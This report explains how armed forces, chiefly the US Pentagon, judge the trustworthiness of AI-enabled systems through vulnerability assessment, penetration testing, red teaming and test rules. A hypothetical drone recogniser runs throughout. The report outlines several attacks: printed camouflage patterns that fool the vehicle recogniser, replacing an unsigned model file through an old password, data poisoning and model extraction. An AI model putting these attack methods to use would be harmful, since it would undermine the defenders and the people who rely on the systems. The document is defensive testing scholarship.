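# Measuring the trustworthiness of military AI: what red teaming, vulnerability assessment and penetration testing contribute

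## Trust, trustworthiness and three kinds of adversarial test

Armed forces test equipment before issuing it to units, and someone then has to decide from the test report whether to use it. AI makes that decision harder. An AI-enabled system is a military system in which at least one function depends on an AI model, and the model has usually learned that function from examples. For instance, developers may supply thousands of labelled photographs of vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. Nobody writes down the rules the model uses to distinguish a tank from a tractor, and testers cannot reliably extract them afterwards. The test report often describes what happened when specialists attacked the system, and a commander has to judge what those results show about how it will behave in a war, where an enemy will attack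 it too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how far people can rely on a system to do what they require under stated conditions, including attack. Trust is how far an operator or commander is willing to rely on it. Either can rise without the other. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), recalls how American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service. The airline publicised that the first flight carried its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This might well have reassured passengers, but it was of no use to regulators because it did not make the aircraft any safer. A force needs calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers do measure operators' trust, but those measurements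 do not show how trustworthy the system is.

Tate considers a system trustworthy if, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and if the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. The last condition is easy to forget. Tate cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice it raised costs without finding more cancers, a failure that a test of the model alone would have missed.

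People in different roles also need different kinds of trust. An operator has to know whether to rely on the machine at a given moment, which depends as much on training and screen design as on test results. The commander or official who authorises its use needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. Tate notes that early bridge builders often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry, and he thinks machine learning is at that stage.

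*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, gives a longer list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such a system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent, which depends on the people behind it; explainable and interpretable, so that others can tell how it works and what its output means; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. "Valid" means that objective evidence shows the system meets the requirements of a specific use, and "reliable" means that it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. Adversarial tests bear most directly on security and resilience, where NIST's concerns include adversarial examples (inputs that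 an attacker has altered to make a model err) and data poisoning (tampering with the training examples).

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It also holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a high score for security cannot make up for a recognition system's failure to recognise. The list of characteristics may change because NIST is revising the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes online that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

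A much narrower definition also appears in Pentagon work. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides from the research organisation MITRE, reproduces NIST's characteristics and then defines trustworthiness as the degree to which an information system can preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, along with individuals' privacy. According to the slides, the Pentagon now follows this definition. The wording matches NIST's glossary entry *trustworthiness (system)*, which comes from a guide to information systems.

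In information security, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity that they cannot alter it, and availability that authorised users can access it. A definition of trustworthiness based only on these properties does not require a model to be right. A recogniser that labels every ambulance a missile launcher would still meet it if the label arrived encrypted, unaltered and on time. NIST's glossary entry for *trustworthiness* includes broader definitions, one requiring correct operation and another requiring demonstrable compliance with stated requirements. NIST warns against treating the glossary's entries as official or preferred, so anyone who claims that a system is trustworthy should state which definition they are using.

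### Vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and red teaming

Security specialists distinguish three ways of examining a system from an attacker's perspective. The three differ in what the testers are trying to achieve and how much they are allowed to do.

| Test | Goal | Attacker's freedom | Output | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Find as many weaknesses as possible | Little or none: testers inspect and scan, usually without attacking | A ranked list | Whether an attacker could use the weaknesses, singly or together |
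| Penetration test | Exploit weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get | Real attacks on agreed parts, within limits of time, resources and skill | A demonstrated route and its effect | Weaknesses off the route; parts outside the agreed scope |
| Red teaming | Reach an adversary's objective against the system and its people | Any technique the imitated adversary might use, within legal and ethical limits | The objective achieved or blocked, and how the defenders fared | Other objectives, other adversaries, other routes |

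A hypothetical drone carries a camera and a model that recognises vehicles. It radios each picture and the model's label to an operator, who decides whether to report a target.

The vulnerability assessment follows the sequence that *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) recommends, beginning with an inventory of the training pictures and their origins, the model and its version, the software libraries, and the connections. The assessors compare this inventory with catalogues of known attacks, scan the training data for signs of tampering, and check who has permission to change what. Their report ranks the weaknesses they found, but they have not tried to exploit any of them. The top item is the model file, which anyone on the maintenance network can replace because the drone never checks a signature. The second is a batch of training pictures from an unverified supplier,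 and the third is the model's likely weakness to printed patterns that researchers have used against similar models. An outdated library is further down the list.

Penetration testers try to replace the drone's model file. Under their rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what they may do, they have two weeks and a replica of the drone's software, and they may not trick the staff. They get into the maintenance network through an old password, swap the file for one that labels tanks as trucks, and see the drone accept it at the next start. The test demonstrates each step of an attack that combines two weaknesses. According to NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing*, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. The penetration tester Bill Sempf told Information Security Buzz that a penetration test has to find one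 vulnerability, while an assessment has to find them all.

An attack on a model can also succeed to different degrees. Harguess and Ward imagine one attack that cuts a detector's accuracy from 90% to 40%, which plainly matters, and another that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, which may matter or not, depending on the task.

The red team's task is to move six armoured vehicles across a valley without the operators reporting them, rather than to test a single component. It considers going after the model file but decides against it because the intrusion might alert the defenders. Instead, it trains a substitute model on public photographs, designs camouflage patterns that fool the substitute, and prints them. On the day, the patterns hide four of the six vehicles from the drone's model, but the operator notices odd shapes in the video and reports the column. The attack on the model largely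 works, but the defenders still prevent the red team from achieving its objective. This result fits the purpose in NIST's glossary entry *red team*, which covers demonstrating what works for the defenders as well as the impact of successful attacks. However, the exercise tests only one team on one day, and a less attentive operator might have let the column through.

People use these terms more loosely than the table defines them. CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, says people often confuse penetration testing with vulnerability testing. "AI red teaming" is used even more loosely. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, applies the term to any third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, whether or not the evaluators imitate an adversary. Elsewhere it often means only prompting a chatbot until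 it produces something its developer has forbidden.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, examined how 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming covered the stages of an engagement. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on the conventional software around it. None of the cyber papers reported a team exploiting an AI component. A typical AI team testing the drone would therefore try images on the model but miss the unsigned file, while a typical cyber team would find the file but wouldn't test the model with a printed pattern.

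### Threat models, learned components and the timing of tests

Which attacks count depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goals. One attacker has only seen the drone fly over and can paint his vehicles. Another has shot one down and can try a million patterns on its model at leisure. A third has an agent at the company that supplies the training images. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their effect, means little without the threat model because it might be tiny for the first attacker and close to 100% for the second.

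Sinha and colleagues report a common criticism of research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules): researchers leave the threat model implicit and overlook easier ways to the same end, such as a web search. In the military case, an easier way might be to hide a target from a drone under a tarpaulin instead of attacking the drone's model. Rules of engagement deserve the same scrutiny, because they bind only the testers. The penetration testers were not allowed to trick the drone's maintenance staff, but a foreign intelligence service would probably start there.

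The drone's recogniser is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour came from training data rather than a programmer's instructions. Harguess and Ward contrast such components with rule-based software. They say that attackers can target the data and inputs as well as the code, defenders find the behaviour hard to explain, and failures are non-deterministic. Strictly speaking, though, an image recogniser with fixed settings will generally give the same picture the same label every time. Its failures are hard to predict because no written rule connects the pictures, so a thousand correct labels do not establish how it will label the next one.

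Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software can be unpredictable too. A timing error in the code of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s, and faults of that type are hard to reproduce. In a widely used web server, changing a few bytes of the input could give an attacker control of the machine. They conclude that AI testing belongs inside established software testing. This is a persuasive argument for sharing methods, but it does not address what happens after the test. Small code changes often fix a conventional flaw, as Sinha and colleagues point out, whereas researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress on robustness. Retraining the drone's model on the patterns that fooled it may also change how it handles pictures it used to get right, in which case the earlier test results no longer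 apply.

This last problem makes the usual sequence of military testing harder to follow. Developmental testers check the system against its specifications and look for faults while engineers can still change the design. Operational testers have typical users run the whole system in conditions as close to combat as possible, to inform the decision to field it. US forces divide the stages of their cyber testing the same way. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional order for aircraft, in which a design passes developmental tests, moves on to operational ones, and goes back to developmental testing if it fails those.

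That clear division worked for about 70 years, but the committee concluded that it fails for AI. A fielded model is certain to meet conditions that were missing from its training data, so the people who maintain it have to monitor, retrain and retest it for as long as it is in use. NIST (2026) has since presented a mathematical proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating in AI security. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The first things for a commander to look for in a test report are therefore a date and a version number.

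### When a number is a measurement

Whether arithmetic on numbers is meaningful depends on the kind of scale they come from, as the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens explained in 1946, but people readily do arithmetic with anything that looks like a number.

Categories sort things into groups without ordering them. Pomales and Charnetzki use them sensibly in a checklist for development projects. If the project has defined the limits of the system's hardware, testers should test up to those limits; if not, they should test until the hardware fails. The yes-or-no answer guides the testing and isn't added into a score. Rankings put things in order without fixing the distances between them. Quantities, such as kilometres, hours or vehicles missed, have equal steps and a real zero, so forty missed vehicles are twice as many as twenty.

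Security teams commonly rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. They answer questions with ordered options, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or only by touching the machine, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The scores behave mostly like rankings. A flaw rated 8 should be worse than one rated 4, but it is not necessarily twice as bad, because nobody has identified anything, such as money, hours of outage or lost missions, that doubles between a 4 and an 8.

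Comparing average ratings can give different results on two scales that rank flaws in the same order but space them differently. Suppose drone A has two flaws, both rated 5, and drone B has one rated 2 and one rated 9. B looks worse because it averages 5.5 and A averages 5. A second team uses a scale on which 2 stays 2, 5 becomes 7 and 9 stays 9. A now looks worse because it averages 7 and B still averages 5.5, although neither drone has changed and neither team has made a mistake.

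Attack success rate and robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each within a stated limit, are genuine quantities. But both describe how a model performs under particular attacks, which is only part of a system's trustworthiness. Pomales and Charnetzki call their checklist part of a "trustworthiness metric", but it records how carefully a team specified and built the system, and a careful team can still produce a poor recogniser. They offer it mainly as an aid to planning tests, and it is better suited to that than to measuring trustworthiness.

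### From finding to decision

To make discussions of trust more precise, Tate proposes the assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt his framework. In an assurance case based on adversarial tests, the findings support an estimate, the estimate supports a claim about the system, and the claim supports the decision to field it.

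Suppose that after the red team's visit the drone's testers run a longer trial, and their finding is that the printed patterns hide a vehicle from the model in 14 of 20 passes. The estimate extends this finding to other passes in similar conditions, where an enemy with the same means would succeed between 46% and 88% of the time, at 95% confidence. The claim is about the whole system in a particular use, for example that the drone and its operators are good enough to search open country for vehicles but not to declare a road clear. Someone in authority then makes the decision to accept the drone for that use, restrict it or send it back.

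Each step can fail separately. The estimate is unreliable if all 20 passes took place at noon in clear weather, or if the testers assumed a weaker enemy than the real one. The claim about the system is unsupported if it rests on a figure for the model alone, since operators may catch what the model misses, or may rely on it so much that they stop looking. Test results alone can't settle the decision either, because, according to Tate, the confidence an authority should require depends on the potential risks and benefits. The same 20 passes might be enough to let a unit use the drone to look for vehicles, but far too few to let it use the drone to aim at them.

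## Cyber tests of US weapon systems

US forces have an established way of testing their own weapon systems with cyberattacks, and people who test military AI have copied much of it. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) sets out six phases. Developmental testers and the contractor handle the first four, and operational testers handle the last two. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has extended these phases to AI.

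The 2020 text is version 2.0 with one round of changes, and the Pentagon has since split its subject across newer documents. A webinar from the Pentagon's information centre CSIAC (2023) presented the six phases as "current" alongside planned guidance. In February 2025 the Pentagon issued a guidebook only for operational cyber tests. That July, another CSIAC webinar, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025), introduced version 3 of the guidebook for developmental tests. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February 2026, makes developmental testing a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. The Navy's operational testers still cite the six phases. A separate manual covers operational tests of AI.

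### The first four phases

In phase 1, the testers work out what the security requirements demand and whether they are measurable. In phase 2, they map the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker might get in. For the hypothetical drone with the vehicle recogniser, these would include the radio link, the maintenance network and the supplier of training pictures. The testers then trace how an intruder could get from each point to something the mission depends on. They repeat both phases before each later phase, because a new radio or enemy technique can open a route that is not on the old map.

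In phase 3, cooperative vulnerability identification, testers look for weaknesses with the engineers' help, the developers fix them, and the testers check the fixes. The Department of Defense quotes one programme office whose phase 3 test found vulnerabilities that its earlier check of security controls had missed. The manager postponed the next test to correct them. The developer estimated that fixing them after fielding would have cost significantly more.

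In phase 4, the adversarial developmental test, a team attacks the system with methods typical of real adversaries, preferably while operators and defenders are at work. The team is allowed to corrupt and break things if engineers can restore the equipment quickly. Otherwise, the rules of engagement are tighter and the test is less thorough.

A programme may go on to operational testing with known flaws, as long as it documents them. This tempts teams to avoid testing the flaws, but the Department of War now forbids them from leaving a component out of developmental tests on the grounds that they know it will fail.

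### The two final assessments

In Phase 5, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, an operational test agency openly examines a production-representative system with its intended users present. The testers scan the system and its networks, try to exploit what they find, check who can reach which functions, inspect the hardware and interview staff. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) insists on full access and help from the system's own experts, according to its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025). The assessment also serves as reconnaissance for the red team. The agency tries to schedule it early enough for developers to fix what it finds, but late enough that the findings still describe the system the red team will attack.

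In Phase 6, the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a unit that has trained with the system, while the unit tries to carry out its mission and its network defenders respond. The National Security Agency must have certified the red team if the test runs over Pentagon networks. The system under test includes the operators, the maintainers, the training and the help desk. The red team may start from inside the system, near it or outside it, depending on which enemy it is imitating.

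The Department of Defense explains that "adversarial" describes only the focus of an adversarial assessment, which the test agency, the programme office and expert users design together.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests for major programmes. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) lists the minimum data for both assessments. The Pentagon has replaced that memorandum twice, but it is still a clear guide to what testers record. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for the drone.

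| What testers record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point and technique | Maintenance network, using an old password |
| Level of difficulty | Medium |
| Time to execute | 6 hours |
| Success or failure | Success: the team replaces the model file |
| Time for defenders to detect it | 19 hours |
| Time for defenders to mitigate it | 2 hours, by closing the account |
| Time to restore the mission | 5 hours, from a clean copy |
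| Effect on the mission | The unit reports 6 of 20 vehicles, down from 17 |

The difficulty grades describe how much training and support an attacker needs. A person without formal training or material support can carry out a "low" attack. A "medium" attack requires some of both, and a "high" attack requires state-of-the-art training and ample support, such as a nation state can provide.

DOT&E wants testers to assess the effect on the mission with the measures they already use to judge whether the system works, such as the number of vehicles reported. This makes the result useful to a commander, who will care that the unit missed 14 vehicles but may not care that an intruder reached a certain server. DOT&E's 2018 revision of the *Procedures* likewise defines the purpose of the tests as finding out whether the system lets operators carry out critical missions. When direct measurement would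 be unsafe or impractical, experts instead grade the effect as minor, major or severe. These grades are opinions and are best read separately from the counts.

Some of the recorded events are simulated events called "white cards", such as a note telling the defenders that an intruder has shut down a server. Testers use them when a real attack might damage a fragile or operationally critical system, or when the red team can't get in but the testers still want to see how the unit would cope with an intruder.

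### From the record to a verdict

OPTEVFOR defines cyber survivability as a system's capability to survive and operate after exposure to cyber threats. Its evaluators assess whether the system and its people can prevent an attack, mitigate its effects and recover from it, but they do not combine the results into a number.

After a test, a "data scoring board" checks that the testers collected all the required data and notes where they departed from the plan and what limited the test. It does not give a score. Cyber specialists then review the draft findings, a working group goes through them for each of the main questions about the mission, and two more boards examine the result before the director of the force agrees to it. The evaluators can find a system "Not Cyber Survivable", and that finding stands without a new test as long as neither the system nor the threat changes.

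The Navy organizes its analysis by deficiency, which it defines as a weakness or chain of weaknesses that lets an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. The drone's old password and its unsigned model file would count as one deficiency because an attacker needs both. To rate a deficiency's severity, evaluators weigh its effect on the mission against the physical access, credentials, special knowledge and custom-made tools the attack required. They also consider which of the attacker's abilities the testers merely assumed.

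The Navy's red team will not carry out destructive attacks, so a deficiency sheet may describe worse damage than the test produced. It is reasonable not to damage a ship to test its software, but the damage described beyond what was observed is an expert's inference. The force is also wary of laboratory tests, because a laboratory copy may have flaws that the fielded system lacks, or the reverse, and operators may behave differently there. According to the handbook, testers who substitute a laboratory for the real environment may be unable to reach any verdict on survivability.

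The office whose system is under test pays for the Navy's planning, testing and reporting. If its money does not arrive 45 days before the start, the test may not take place. The director of the force has the final say on the scope, which offers some protection against pressure from the office that is paying.

### What the tests found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128) in October 2018. For this review, its auditors read the Pentagon's reports on selected weapon systems tested between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials, but ran no tests of their own. The Pentagon was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapon programmes.

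Testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one system, developers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Detection was also poor. When one team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

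These results are old and cover only some systems, so they do not give a past or current failure rate for US weapons. Some programme officials dismissed the findings as unrealistic. GAO thought the problems were probably worse than reported, because testers had not examined every programme or imitated every kind of threat. A second GAO review, in March 2021, found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and its access to experts. However, three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in those contracts when they were awarded. Phase 1 is hard to carry out without written requirements for what the system must withstand.

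### Severity scores and the attacker's effort

Officials who must compare dozens of systems would like a numerical score. Test reports already include severity scores for the vulnerabilities that scans reveal, because the Department of War asks for them. The best-known scoring scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates each flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a flaw typically scores 9.8 if it lets an attacker take complete control of a system remotely over a network, with no password and no help from a user. The same flaw scores 6.8 if the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The flaw that requires physical access may be the more urgent one for a drone that never joins an open network but is plugged into a mechanic's laptop after every flight.

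CVSS is useful for sorting a long list of repairs, but totals and averages of its scores can be misleading. Suppose testers find four flaws in the drone, all rated 6. The total is 24 and the average is 6. They search for another week and find six more, all rated 2. The drone hasn't changed, but it looks less secure by the total, which rises to 36, and more secure by the average, which falls to 3.6. A total also doesn't reflect how flaws combine, which is why the Navy assesses chains.

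Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took the objection further in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). They found no adequate justification for how the formula assigns numbers to ordered answers such as "low" and "high" and does arithmetic on them. If they are right, the problem affects even a single score, not just sums of scores.

Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood worked on DARPA-funded experiments in which a red team attacked laboratory networks. In *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance* (2000), they proposed judging a system by the effort an adversary needs to defeat it, including the effort spent preparing the attack. Effort measured in hours is a genuine quantity, unlike a severity score. They concluded from their early results that adversary effort was a meaningful way to describe a system's strengths and weaknesses.

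It can also test a defender's assumptions. In 2001, Dorene Kewley and John Lowry reported that extra layers of defence did not automatically make the attackers' job harder in experiments in the same DARPA programme. Attackers could look for a route the layers did not cover.

The hours an attack takes are hard to interpret because they depend on the team as much as on the system. A team that has attacked similar radios before may need two days for an attack that takes a newcomer two months. The second attack usually takes far less time than the first because the team has already written its tools. A phase 6 red team that starts with the phase 5 findings skips much of the reconnaissance that an enemy would have to do.

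Work factor is therefore most useful as a comparison. If equally skilled teams with the same information need 30 hours to defeat the old version of a system and 90 to defeat the new one, the change probably helped. The 90-hour figure alone would be much harder to interpret. The DOT&E records list the time and the attacker's skill in separate entries, which is more informative than a single figure for effort.

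### What a failed attack shows

GAO's two-person team took control of one system in a day, so no later test can show that the system was safe from a day's attack. A better team might have done it in an hour. Had the two testers given up after a day, they would have shown only that they could not take control in that time with the tools they had. Such tests can therefore refute a claim that a system is secure, but not prove it.

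In the early 1970s, the US armed forces had groups of specialists called "tiger teams" try to break into shared computers, and the teams usually succeeded. The US Air Force wanted to know whether it could let people with different security clearances use one computer running Multics, an operating system whose designers had taken unusual care over security. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked it for the Air Force and reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) that they had found ways in through the hardware, software and operating procedures.

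The testers considered Multics significantly better than other systems of the time and good enough for a benign setting in which all users had at least a Secret clearance, but not for open use by people without clearances. Patching the holes they had found would not have shown that the system was secure, because nobody knew how many others remained. Schell later argued for systems with a core small and simple enough for people to verify its design, rather than endless rounds of attack and repair.

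A successful attack also has limits as evidence, because it refutes only claims that cover that attack. If the red team started with an administrator's password provided through a white card, its success does not contradict a claim about security against outsiders. The officials who called GAO's findings unrealistic were making this kind of argument, which is fair when they can say which assumption was unrealistic and why. That would be hard to do for the test in which the team guessed a password in nine seconds.

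A failed attack is still some evidence that a system has no exploitable weakness, and that evidence is stronger if the team was likely to find any weakness that existed. Suppose 50 of 100 systems have a weakness that an enemy could exploit. A team that finds such weaknesses 80% of the time would miss 10 of the 50, and its attacks would also fail on the 50 systems without one. Of the 60 systems that survive, 10 are weak, so the chance of a weakness has fallen from 50% to about 17%. A team that finds 20% of such weaknesses would lower it only to 44%.

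The share of systems that are weak before testing matters just as much. If 95 of the 100 systems are weak, which is closer to what GAO described, the good team misses 19 of them and also finds no weakness in the five sound ones. A system that passes the test then still has a 79% chance (19 of 24) of being weak.

Nobody knows a red team's success rate exactly, but records of its effort and coverage help people estimate it. The Department of Defense already requires phase 5 reports to describe failed attempts as well as successful ones. A list of 60 techniques, with the parts of the system the team tried them on and the hours it spent, is much better evidence than a statement that the team did not get in. The test agency could also plant weaknesses and count how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

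Testers can record their coverage most easily when they can list everything there is to attack, such as a network's ports, accounts and programs. The drone's recogniser has no comparable list, because an attacker can alter a picture in practically endless ways. For AI, the Department of War tells testers to consider tampering with training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and theft of a model through its outputs. It sets no standard for how many attacks of each kind a team must try before its failure to break the system counts as evidence of security.

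## The Pentagon's rules for testing AI-enabled systems

Cyber testers look for ways to break into the drone and swap its model file. They don't normally check how well the original model recognises tanks, which the Pentagon tests under separate rules. DOT&E issued the main rules for operational tests in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December. Testers who follow it judge whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system, whether troops can use and maintain it in the field, whether it survives attack and, if it is a weapon, whether it destroys its targets.

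The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, as the drone's recogniser did. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. DOT&E promised to add them once the test procedures mature. Even so, the manual includes "hallucinations", the usual name for false statements by generative models, among the things test planners should allow for.

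### The withheld test data

Developers train a model on one set of examples and tune its settings with a second set from the same source. They share a third set with the testers so that both sides can check the finished model in the same way. Under the manual, the testers also need a fourth set that the developers never see. This independent test dataset must not share any examples with the other three. It has to represent real operations and contain both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples, and the testers should keep adding to it.

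The secrecy matters because developers who know the test pictures can fit the model to them without meaning to cheat. They try a setting and keep it if the score rises. After a few hundred rounds, a high score may show only that the model suits those pictures.

The rule is sound, but a team could follow it exactly and still set an easy test. Two frames taken a second apart count as different examples, so one could go into the training data and the other into the withheld set, although both show the same tank from the same angle in the same light. Dividing the pictures by flight or location would be safer. Reusing the withheld pictures is another problem. If the testers run 20 versions of the model on them and report every score, the developers learn which changes help on those pictures without seeing them.

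The testers also need to know what the model learned from, so the manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting them the training data and the model's technical specifications. The contractor may not have sold these to the government. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover training data, and that the wording on "software" may not cover the model. With some systems, government testers cannot give the model images they have chosen and have to judge it from the whole system's behaviour.

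### Accuracy, precision and recall

Test strategies under the manual must include measures of the model's performance such as accuracy, precision and recall. Testers calculate all three by counting the model's right and wrong answers. Suppose the testers show the drone's model 1,000 withheld pictures, of which 100 contain an armoured vehicle.

| | Model reports a vehicle | Model reports no vehicle |
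|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present (100 pictures) | 80 | 20 |
| No vehicle present (900 pictures) | 40 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which here is 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of the model's vehicle detections that are right, which is 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, which is 80 of 100, or 80%.

A useless model can have high accuracy. One that never reported anything would be right about the 900 empty pictures and score 90%. The Department of Defense gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate.

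Precision depends heavily on how common the targets are. Suppose the drone flies over quieter country, where only 10 pictures in 1,000 contain a vehicle, and the model's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. It finds 8 of the 10 vehicles and raises about 44 false alarms over the 990 empty pictures. Precision drops from 67% to 15%, so an operator should no longer take most reports seriously, even though accuracy rises slightly, to 95%. This is a good reason for the manual's insistence that test data represent real operations.

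Developers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The drone's model scores 0.73. A model with the two figures swapped would get the same score, but it would miss 33 vehicles in 100 instead of 20 and raise fewer than half as many false alarms. A commander escorting a convoy would probably want the drone's model, while one with a single analyst to check every report might want the other. According to the Department of Defense, a general-purpose balanced score is almost never the ideal target for training a military model.

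These measures also describe only the pictures in the test. If no vehicle in the withheld set has a printed pattern on it, a recall of 80% does not measure how well the system would detect enemy vehicles that do.

### The model inside the system

The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. One reason is that a model compressed to run on a drone's small hardware may give different answers from the laboratory version. Testers also have to consider the consequences of errors, since a false alarm that an operator quickly dismisses matters less than one that sends a patrol down the wrong road.

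Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This wording is odd, because an operator with complete confidence in a bad recogniser would satisfy it. More usefully, the same list also requires testers to find out how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends checking across operational conditions whether users' trust is calibrated to the system's performance.

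Adversarial tests come under "live-fire" testing, a term that traditionally meant firing real munitions at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew would survive. For AI, the Department of Defense adds "counter-AI techniques" and four named attacks:

- **Data poisoning** here covers tampering with test data as well as training data.
- **Interrogation** is querying a system to get information out of it.
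- **Evasion** is deceiving a system in use, for example with the drone red team's printed patterns.
- **Extraction** usually means reverse-engineering sensitive information from a model's answers, which is how the AI guidebook uses the word.

The manual's glossary defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques". This describes routine intelligence analysis, so a team that took the definition literally would not be testing an attack.

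The manual refers testers to companion documents for general survivability procedures. Like the Pentagon's manual for developmental cyber tests, it sets no minimum number of attack attempts. It also does not specify a threat model or an acceptable attack success rate. One team could test a single printed pattern for an afternoon and another could test hundreds over three months, and both could report that they had covered evasion.

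### "Quantify, where possible"

The manual does not call for a single trust value. The word "trustworthiness" appears only in the glossary's definition of evasion. The closest the manual comes to requiring numbers is an instruction to "characterize and quantify, where possible," the risks to users, the aims of the tests, the acquisition programme and military operations.

The manual doesn't specify a unit or a method, or who decides that a risk is impossible to quantify. The drone's testers can count false alarms per flight hour and estimate how often a known pattern hides a vehicle. But they have no record of past cases from which to estimate the chance that a foreign agent has got a job at the company supplying the training pictures. They might write "medium", or they might average three experts' percentages, which would look more scientific but rest on no more evidence.

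This latitude is probably wise, because programmes required to give a number for every risk would invent some of them. But officials can't safely compare figures from two programmes unless both used the same method.

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI, puts more emphasis than the Pentagon's rules on who is accountable for a system, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has less force than JSP 936 or the Pentagon's rules, because it offers guidance to governments that set their own military test rules.

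### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The Pentagon's developmental testers published two guidebooks in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems in February and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. Both are advisory, but they explain much better than the manual why it is difficult to draw general conclusions from adversarial tests of AI.

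The Department of Defense concludes that the usual methods for testing conventional equipment tend to make systems with learned components look more predictable than they are. Testers using these methods choose a spread of conditions, measure performance at each and assume that it changes smoothly in between. This works for a radio, which will very likely work at 7 kilometres if it works at 5 and at 10. An image-recognition system, however, might find a tank at 500 metres and at 1,000 but miss it at 750 because a shadow falls across the turret. The department advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to look for the worst cases by red teaming, using each result to guide the next attempt.

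Red-team results and accuracy on ordinary pictures measure different things, and averaging them would be a mistake. If a red team fools the model in 30 of 40 attempts, that does not mean the model fails 75% of the time in ordinary use, because the team was looking for failures. And 94% accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show how well the model will perform against an enemy who is also looking for failures.

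The autonomous-systems guidebook covers machines that act on their own in the physical world. In it, the Department of Defense holds that testers can measure trustworthiness more objectively than trust. A trustworthy system must first of all perform well. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available, maintainable and understandable to people. It should report problems it can't handle and remain under human control when something goes wrong. Testers must establish the conditions in which the system works, those in which it doesn't, and those in which nobody knows whether it will. There is no obvious way to show the last group in a single score, though a commander would want to know about it.

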